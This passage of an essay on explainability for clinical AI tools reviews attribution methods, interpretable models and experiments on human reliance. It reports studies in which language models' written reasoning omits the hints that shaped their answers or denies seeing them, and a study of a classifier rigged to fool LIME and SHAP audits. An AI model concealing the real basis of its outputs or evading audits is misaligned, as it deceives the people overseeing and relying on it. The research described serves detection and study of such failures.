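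Now suppose that she knows a seizure probably raised the lactate. She needs to know whether the flag would stand without it. The first answer shows that it would. The Shapley values do not, because they would be the same for a tool that flags only patients with both problems:

| | Tool that flags either problem | Tool that flags only both together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each factor | ½ | ½ |
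| Effect of removing lactate | the flag stays | the flag disappears |
| Smallest change that clears the flag | both factors | either factor |

The seizure undermines the second tool's flag but not the first tool's.

LIME's result depends on how fast the weights fall with distance. There are four possible versions of this patient: with both problems, with only one or the other, and with neither. If all four count equally, LIME's formula gives each factor 0.5. If the original patient, who has both problems, counts 1, each version with one problem 0.5 and the version with neither 0.1, each factor gets only 0.2. The formula then gives a patient with neither problem a score of 0.67, although the tool gives her 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a formula may not describe a tool faithfully when the tool's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring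 how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

The Shapley values also depend on how we choose to replace removed readings. Suppose we use the readings of random patients, of whom 10% have high lactate and, independently, 20% have low blood pressure. The tool flags 28% of such patients, so the values of the two factors sum to 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and each factor gets 0.36 instead of 0.5.

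### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs that an explanation cites and checks whether the output stays the same. The comprehensiveness test removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes.

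Whether the explanation "the tool flagged her because of high lactate" passes each test depends on the tool. For the tool that flags either problem, high lactate alone is enough to keep the flag, so the explanation passes the first test. It fails the second because removing lactate changes nothing. For the tool that requires both problems, the results are reversed.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two tests may both be right. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle what it claims about the tool or which comparisons are relevant to that claim, so people have to justify those choices by the purpose and setting. They examine the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which list the principal reasons for the refusal. A US bank has proposed choosing those reasons with a version of Shapley values, and Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports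 some of the choices in the bank's procedure and leaves others unresolved. The doctor whose patient had a seizure has an easier choice, because she wants to know what the tool's output would be without the lactate reading.

Explanation methods commonly conflict in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

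Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed severely about a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-ranked words matched in both word and position. LIME and SHAP agreed much better on images, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings of image regions, but two other methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they did not know how to choose.

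Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions. As Sarpong and Commey say, the question of which method is correct is therefore usually ill-posed. But a doctor who asks a definite question can still get a wrong answer. Whether the flag would remain without the lactate reading, for example, is a fact about the tool that anyone who can run it can check.

### Explanations that ignore the tool or hide its bias

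Other experiments found explanations that seemed to have little to do with the tool. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced what the network had learned with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the highlighted images before and after. A faithful explanation should change, because the network no longer recognises anything. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM still produced almost the same image. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

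A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation stays the same after a network is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be about the relationship between the scan and the diagnosis. Two methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed both tests.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result of the first test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed. The original failure still shows that an explanation can look convincing to a doctor whether or not the network has learned anything, but it does not prove that the method is useless.

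A dishonest vendor can also design a tool to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such a tool in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They started with a classifier that labelled defendants high risk purely because they were African-American. LIME and SHAP explain a tool by running it on artificially altered copies of a case, so the researchers added a program that recognised such copies. The combined tool used race for real defendants and an irrelevant feature for the copies.

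LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test data. SHAP was harder to fool, with race dropping from first place in its ranking in 84% of cases when the tool used one irrelevant feature for the copies and in 67% when it used two. The version built to fool LIME still treated every real defendant in the test data the way the racist classifier would have, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91% of them.

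Herbert would learn nothing about April's treatment from such an explanation. But the tool's outputs for real people are still biased, so comparing its recommendations across groups, as *Against Interpretability* proposes, would reveal the bias. Better explanation methods may help too. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. A vendor who knew which combination the auditor used might be able to adapt the tool to evade it.

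The weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited also affects tools that were not designed to deceive. An altered copy of a patient's record may describe a patient who could not exist, and a tool's output for such a patient can be more or less arbitrary. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that remove inputs. It also criticises methods that measure the effect of tiny changes, because tiny changes may not predict the effect of larger ones. It proposes training the model on the kinds of altered input that the explanation will use, but a hospital cannot do this with a tool it has already bought.

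Researchers have not settled the matter since. *XAI-Units* (2025) still describes disagreement between methods as a problem and proposes unit tests for them, like the small checks that programmers run on software. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated modestly with how much a feature mattered (0.26 and 0.28 in two settings) but did not reliably show whether it pushed the output up or down. Features inside a language model are a special case, and SHAP may do better on a dozen clinical readings, but a doctor would still want evidence of that for her own tool.

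### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Because of such problems, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should stop adding explanations to opaque tools and build interpretable models instead. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the tool in every case would make the tool unnecessary, while one that does not is wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a clinician has little reason to trust it about a particular patient.

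Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a tool's outputs well and still be wrong about how the tool produces them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the secret risk score used in US courts, with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's explanation wrongly attributed the use of race to COMPAS, the reverse of the case that Slack and colleagues constructed.

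The dilemma is a strong objection to explanations that approximate the whole tool, but a weaker one to narrower explanations, such as "the flag would stand even if lactate were normal". These can be incomplete without being false, as Buijsman argued about counterfactuals.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue that we ask for explanations because we want the actual reasons for a decision, so that we can plan, or blame somebody who acted on bad grounds. They object that post hoc methods often cannot serve these purposes, because they construct an account after the fact that need not contain the actual reasons. Babic and Cohen therefore doubt that the law should require such explanations. Their objection also applies to the simpler model that Baum and colleagues would let Herbert take reasons from, since he might defend a reason that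 played no part in the recommendation.

Interpretable models avoid these problems, but they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee motivate SHAP by observing that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* such a trade-off. Her best example is a model with three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

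- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On the Broward County data, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

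Lundberg and Lee's claim and Rudin's are compatible, and which matters more depends on the data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as age or lactate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. The studies Buijsman cites support the same conclusion. For images, Rudin accepts that complex networks brought major gains, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. She also admits that interpretable models take more work and that many organisations lack the expertise.

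Even a small loss of accuracy matters when a tool is used on many people. If an interpretable tool is one percentage point less accurate than an opaque one, a hospital that screens 10,000 patients with it gets 100 more wrong outputs. The hospital makes better decisions overall only if understanding the tool helps its doctors correct more than 100 errors that they would otherwise have missed.

Rudin makes two policy proposals that do not depend on settling the general dispute. One would forbid opaque tools in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque tool to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. It seems hard to object to, because a hospital needs that figure to judge whether a tool's accuracy justifies its opacity.

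### Language models that write out their reasoning

Language models can write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, unlike a LIME explanation, which is produced afterward. But they may leave out whatever actually determined the answer, even though they resemble a colleague's account of his reasons and so seem to be what Herbert needs.

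Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one experiment, they gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and gave plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

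In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions they gave to models trained to reason at length before answering. When models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed this in their written reasoning was often below 20%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) relays cases in which models even wrote that they saw no hints.

Newer results vary widely. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a study by Young of 12 models found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on a model's training than on its size. Another study found that rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without making the answers less accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions and found that models trained to reason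 at length did better than others, though not perfectly. The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

It is also debatable whether reasoning that omits a hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can still be faithful. People leave things out of their explanations too, and Baum and colleagues allow an explanation to be selective. But if the hint changed the answer, even a selective explanation should include it.

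Some researchers test the reasoning more directly by cutting it short or inserting a mistake into one step and checking whether the answer changes (*Lie to Me*, 2026). If it does not, the answer probably did not depend on the part they cut or changed. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can detect from the reasoning what a model is doing. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease in monitorability, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

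A doctor's own opinion may be the most troublesome hint she can give a language model. Suppose she writes "probably viral" in the notes and asks for a diagnosis. The model answers that the illness is viral, citing the patient's mild fever and normal blood pressure. She may take this as independent support, but the model might have answered differently without her remark, and its stated reasoning may not show this. She can check whether her remark affected the answer by submitting the same notes without it and comparing the results.

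## Whether explanations help people decide when to follow the tool

Someone can understand a faithful explanation and still make the wrong decision. Many researchers have tested whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Most of their participants are paid volunteers from online platforms, who judge hotel reviews, solve puzzles or guess people's incomes. These volunteers have no training in the task and little to lose, so they may behave differently from doctors. But researchers can recruit them by the hundred and compare those who see only a tool's answers with those who also see explanations.

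### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often people agree with a tool reveals little about how they rely on it, because they might have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the tool's, and then let them change it. They look only at cases in which the first answer differed from the tool's, and calculate two shares:

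- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the tool was right, the share in which she switches to the tool's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the tool was wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

Someone who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Someone who ignores it scores the reverse.

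The doctor in the earlier example is right in 140 of 200 yes-or-no cases, and her tool is right in 170. They disagree in 72 cases, of which the tool gets 51 right and the doctor 21. Suppose she works through three comparable sets of cases, one without explanations and one with each of two kinds of explanation.

| | Switches to a correct tool | Resists a wrong tool | Correct decisions out of 200 |
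|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 51 (59%) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 163 |
| Explanation A | 40 of 51 (78%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 169 |
| Explanation B | 40 of 51 (78%) | 16 of 21 (76%) | 175 |

Both explanations improve her decisions, but only B helps her tell when the tool is right. Without an explanation, she follows the tool in 30 + 7 = 37 of the 72 disagreements and is right in 44 of the 72. If she had picked those 37 at random, she would have been right in about 36, or eight fewer. With explanation A, she follows the tool in 51 disagreements and is right in 50 of the 72, again eight more than the roughly 42 expected if she had picked at random. The whole benefit of A therefore comes from following a good tool more often, and just telling her to trust it might have worked as well. With B, she is right in about 16 more cases than if she had picked at random.

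*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two effects in a similar way. The distinction matters because an explanation like A would do harm if the tool were usually wrong when it disagreed with her.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the tool together are more accurate than either is alone. With explanation A, the doctor and the tool fall just short of this standard, because she corrects 10 of the tool's errors but rejects 11 of its right answers. With explanation B, she corrects 16 errors and rejects 11 right answers.

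Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people asked for a first answer may become attached to it. Hospital software also often shows a flag before the doctor has made up her mind.

### Early experiments

Two studies published in 2021 made many researchers doubt that explanations improve decisions. In a series of experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model appeared to use either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely, and people who saw either formula were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information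 had distracted them.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues objected that explanations had seemed to help in earlier studies only when the tool was more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow the tool would raise their scores. They had participants judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, using tools about as accurate as the participants themselves. People using the tool did better than people alone or the tool alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the tool's answer whether it was right or wrong, as explanation A does.

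Other results were less discouraging. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of attributions for individual outputs. Appropriate reliance improved in two, worsened in two (including Bansal's), and did not change in the fifth.

Their own experiment used hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people paid to invent them. The 199 participants each judged 16 reviews, saw the tool's verdict, and could then change their answer. For about half the participants, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the verdict.

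| | Switched to a correct tool | Resisted a wrong tool | Accuracy before the tool's answer | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In the first row's experiment, Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that the tool was right on exactly half of those that participants saw. Anyone who had always followed it would have scored 50%, so the experiment does not show that people gave up a large gain by keeping their own answers. Buijsman cites it as a case in which people wasted a tool that was right 86% of the time, but that figure is for the full collection of reviews.

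Participants without explanations hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. They switched to the tool's answer in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues infer that these participants were good at recognising wrong advice because they rejected it in 71.9% of cases, but this does not follow, since the participants rejected right advice almost as often. Participants who saw highlighted words switched in 38.9% of cases when the tool was right and 30.5% when it was wrong. The gap grew from about 1.5 to about 8 points, so the highlighting may have helped people decide when to follow the tool. But each share has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement could easily be chance.

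Explanations can also make people better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched to the tool's answer when it was correct more often than people who saw only attributions. They also gave in to the tool when it was wrong more often than people who saw no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant, but their size is very uncertain. The interval for the first effect runs from almost zero to about a third.

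### What pooled results show

In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments to make small effects easier to detect. People who had a tool and its explanations did better than people with no tool, but no better than people who saw only the tool's predictions.

The largest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), addresses a broader question. It pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 effects. On average, people with a tool did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the tool. The invented doctor fits this pattern. Without explanations, she makes 163 correct decisions, 23 more than on her own and 7 fewer than the tool alone.

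The losses occurred mostly in tasks where people had to make a decision, rather than create something such as a text or an image. When people were more accurate than the tool, the two together tended to beat either alone, perhaps because someone who is good at a task is also better at judging when to accept help with it. Explanations from the tool made no significant difference.

That last result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. It comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which also differ in their tasks, tools and participants. It also groups all explanations together, which could hide a few very good ones among many useless ones. And the experiments ended before most people had used tools that explain their output in fluent prose.

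In a more recent review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) covered studies up to 2025 and found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than by how much they trusted the tool. The interventions tested, which included explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five, and no explicit effect in six. These counts don't account for the studies' size or quality, so they are only a rough guide. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

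### Explanations that language models write

A language model can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to follow than a list of weights. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of such explanations from the effect of the answer itself. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, all of which involved finding the missing panel in a pattern. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the tool's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered.

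| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the tool's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The tool's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The study was small, and participants had already decided twice before they saw an explanation, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds. A second experiment avoided the repeated decisions by showing separate groups of 20 people all their information at once. People who saw the tool's answer were right in 53.5% to 60.5% of cases, compared with 24.6% for people who didn't, but again none of the kinds of information added to the answer made a significant difference.

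Muralidharan and Savulescu propose giving decision-makers an argument for each recommendation, and expect experts to notice when the argument is bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment relevant to this proposal. In it, 320 people judged from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw the model's argument for it, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

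The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw a neutral argument followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive arguments slowed people down but did not produce the most reliance, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

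This does not refute Muralidharan and Savulescu's claim, which is about experts, but it does show what can happen when readers have nothing to check an argument against. A table listing a student's age, study time and parents' education does not settle whether he passed, and a model can use it to produce a sensible-sounding argument for either answer.

The same pattern appears in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested explanations with a tool that combined several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw a separate recommendation for each kind of data. But explanations made people more willing to follow the tool by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell when the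 tool is right.

### When people can check the answer

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with LSAT questions, which test whether people can follow an argument. They split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions, along with a language model that was right on six. "Recovery" in the table means the participant found the right answer when the model's was wrong.

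| What participants saw | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's own explanations improved both measures, as explanation B does, and the people who read them were the only group to score above the model's 60%. This is the clearest success among the recent experiments, but it needs repeating. The groups were small, nobody measured beforehand how good participants were at such questions, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, so one may be a mistake. Even the best group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

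In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a reason for such differences. They argue that an explanation helps people do better with the tool than either would alone only if it lets them verify that the answer is correct. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the passage it refers to, and may find that a step does not follow. Highlighted words in a hotel review show her which words the tool counted as signs of deception, but don't help her check whether they are.

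In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims each from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and it was wrong about half of them. One group also read the model's reasons for its verdict, a second read its reasons for being more or less certain, and a third read no reasons. Everyone could check the verdict directly by opening the two documents the model had used. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

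| | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

All three groups were much better at recognising wrong answers than the people who judged hotel reviews, and the explanations made no significant difference. The documents are the most likely reason. All but three participants opened at least one, and people named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else. People who saw no explanations were more likely to open every document (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so the explanations may have saved some reading without changing the result.

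The setting made checking unusually easy. There were only two documents, both on the same screen, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people had to click links to outside sources and did so only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants also judged documents by superficial signs. Some trusted a text more because it contained statistics, even though they did not know who wrote it.

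These results favour justifications more than accounts of how the tool works. A document that contradicts a claim shows that the claim is wrong, regardless of how the model reached its verdict. An argument about an LSAT question can be useful even if it does not describe how the answer was produced. But the persuasive arguments failed, which shows that a justification helps only when people can test it.

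### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not think it worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 in five experiments with 731 participants. They argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of checking the tool's answer against those of accepting it, so overreliance can be a reasonable choice rather than a failure to think.

Participants in one study had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated tool. Some explanations showed the tool's route, which people could trace by eye to check whether it crossed a wall. In a hard maze, tracing the route was much less work than solving the maze, and explanations reduced overreliance on the tool. In an easy maze, explanations made little difference because people could find the exit themselves. Explanations were less useful when they took more effort to read, and people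 relied on the tool less blindly when a correct answer earned them more money.

The payments in the hotel-review experiment show how weak the incentive to check can be. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer. A participant who believed that the tool was right 86% of the time, and that checking would catch every error, would expect checking to earn her an extra 0.14 × 12 = about 1.7 cents per review. If she valued her time at €9 an hour, or 15 cents a minute, checking would be worthwhile only if it took less than seven seconds per review.

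A doctor has much more reason to check a sepsis flag than a volunteer has to check an answer in an experiment, because a mistake could kill the patient. Experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals accept wrong answers. But the doctor also has much more reason to save time, because other patients are waiting. The account predicts that she will use an explanation she can check in seconds, such as a single attribution, but not a page of reasoning.

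Designers can also try to force people to think. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, which they call cognitive forcing, on 199 people who had to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the tool's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys.

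Sander de Jong and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2025 with partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. Buijsman bases his claim that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the output easy to check on this study and the maze experiments. He also cites a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers came to rely on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when its answers became worse. Explanations may therefore keep people alert over a long period, an effect that an experiment with a dozen puzzles and a tool of constant quality would not show.

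### How much an explanation could help at best

Before testing an explanation on people, researchers can ask how much it could improve the decisions of someone who made perfect use of it. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun proposed this in *Explanations Are a Means to an End* (2025). They use decision theory, in which the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do with it than without it.

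For example, the tool is right in 51 of its 72 disagreements with the doctor, so without more information she should always follow it. Suppose an explanation divides these disagreements into two groups. In the first, the tool relied heavily on a reading she has reason to doubt.

| | Disagreements | Tool right | Doctor right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation: doubtful reading | 12 | 2 | 10 | Overrule |
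| First explanation: no doubtful reading | 60 | 49 | 11 | Follow |
| Second explanation: doubtful reading | 22 | 12 | 10 | Follow |
| Second explanation: no doubtful reading | 50 | 39 | 11 | Follow |

With the first explanation she can be right in 10 + 49 = 59 disagreements instead of 51, so it is worth up to eight correct decisions. The second explanation is informative too, since the tool is right in 55% of one group and 78% of the other. But she should follow the tool in both groups, so the information is worth nothing for this decision, however well she understands it. It could even do harm if it tempted her to overrule the tool whenever she saw a doubtful reading. (If a wrong treatment were much worse than a missed one, a fall from 78% to 55% might be enough to change her choice, and the explanation would then have some value.)

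A program calculates an attribution from the tool and the patient's data, so someone with both and unlimited time would learn nothing new from it. Doctors have little time and cannot run the tool in their heads, so an attribution still helps them. A document the doctor has not seen, or the result of another test, can add information even for someone with unlimited time.

There are also some errors that no explanation could reveal. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If all of a tool's errors were random, people could do no better than to follow either the tool or their own judgment, whichever was more accurate on average.

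Telling people how accurate a tool is can help them more than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, which also used hotel reviews. Participants who were told the tool's accuracy were better at recognising the cases in which it outperformed them than participants who saw heatmaps of important words. But people do not make full use of accuracy information either. Buijsman describes a 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a tool 81% of the time if they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they believed it was 60% accurate.

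In their second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how often a fixed rule would have been right. The rule was to accept the tool's answer when the tool gave it a much higher probability than any other, and otherwise to keep the participant's. It would have been right in 69.5% of cases, compared with 60.5% for the participants who saw those probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers derived the rule from these same answers, so it might do less well on new ones. The comparison still suggests that the participants had useful information but did not know how to use it.

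### Whether the experiments tested understanding

Buijsman responds to the negative results by arguing that the explanations gave people no real understanding of the tool, since in several experiments they did not help people predict its outputs. If he is right, we can learn little from the experiments about what would happen if people did understand a tool.

Buijsman's reply is fair for the experiments he has in mind, but it does not cover every experiment. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's study, people who saw the formula of a two-feature model could predict its output better than people who could not see the formula. By Buijsman's standard they understood the model better, but their decisions did not improve. Marusich and colleagues mention a 2025 study by David Martens and colleagues that used a language model to turn Shapley values into short stories. People who read the stories understood the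 tool's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values, but were no more or less likely to agree with the tool. This result is weaker evidence, because people can agree with a tool equally often and still choose better when to do so.

The claim that explanations improve decisions when people understand them cannot be tested if its defenders treat every failure to improve decisions as proof that people did not understand. Researchers can avoid this by testing understanding separately and then checking whether people who score well also make better decisions.

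Catching a tool's error takes knowledge of the subject, such as a doctor's knowledge that seizures can raise lactate. People who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine were right about 55% of the time on their own, hardly better than a coin toss. Even if they had understood the tool perfectly, they would not have known which words liars use. Most experiments with volunteers test explanations on people who lack the knowledge that would make the explanations useful, so these experiments give little evidence about experts such as doctors.

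## What happens when professionals receive explanations

Professionals have subject knowledge that most volunteers lack, so explanations should help them more, provided they apply it. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, by giving doctors scans or written cases along with a tool's advice.

### Clinicians and a biased tool

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial testing whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty tool. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without the tool and six with its predictions, and the researchers had deliberately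 biased the tool in three of those six. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not.

On their own, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With the tool, their accuracy was:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tool | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased tool | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians did about 11 points worse with the biased tool. Explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out that explanations undo more than half of the drop.

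The explanations did show what was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians surely knew that low bone density does not cause pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the result. The format may explain it, because marking part of an image shows which area influenced the tool's output but not what the tool detected there. Ribs and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray, so a clinician may have assumed that the tool had detected something in the lung.

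In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) cite two other tests of bad advice. In one, which studied a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. In the other, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem.

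### Heatmaps for inspectors, radiologists and surgeons

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgments about whether products had defects. Some saw only the tool's output, while others also saw a heatmap. The median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps.

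In the second experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) was 79.1% with the tool's output alone and 83.8% with heatmaps. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the share of X-rays with lesions that radiologists identified, heatmaps didn't help them find more disease but raised their accuracy on X-rays without lesions from 67.8% (2 × 79.1 − 90.4) to 77.2% (2 × 83.8 − 90.4). That would mean about 9 fewer false alarms per 100 X-rays without lesions.

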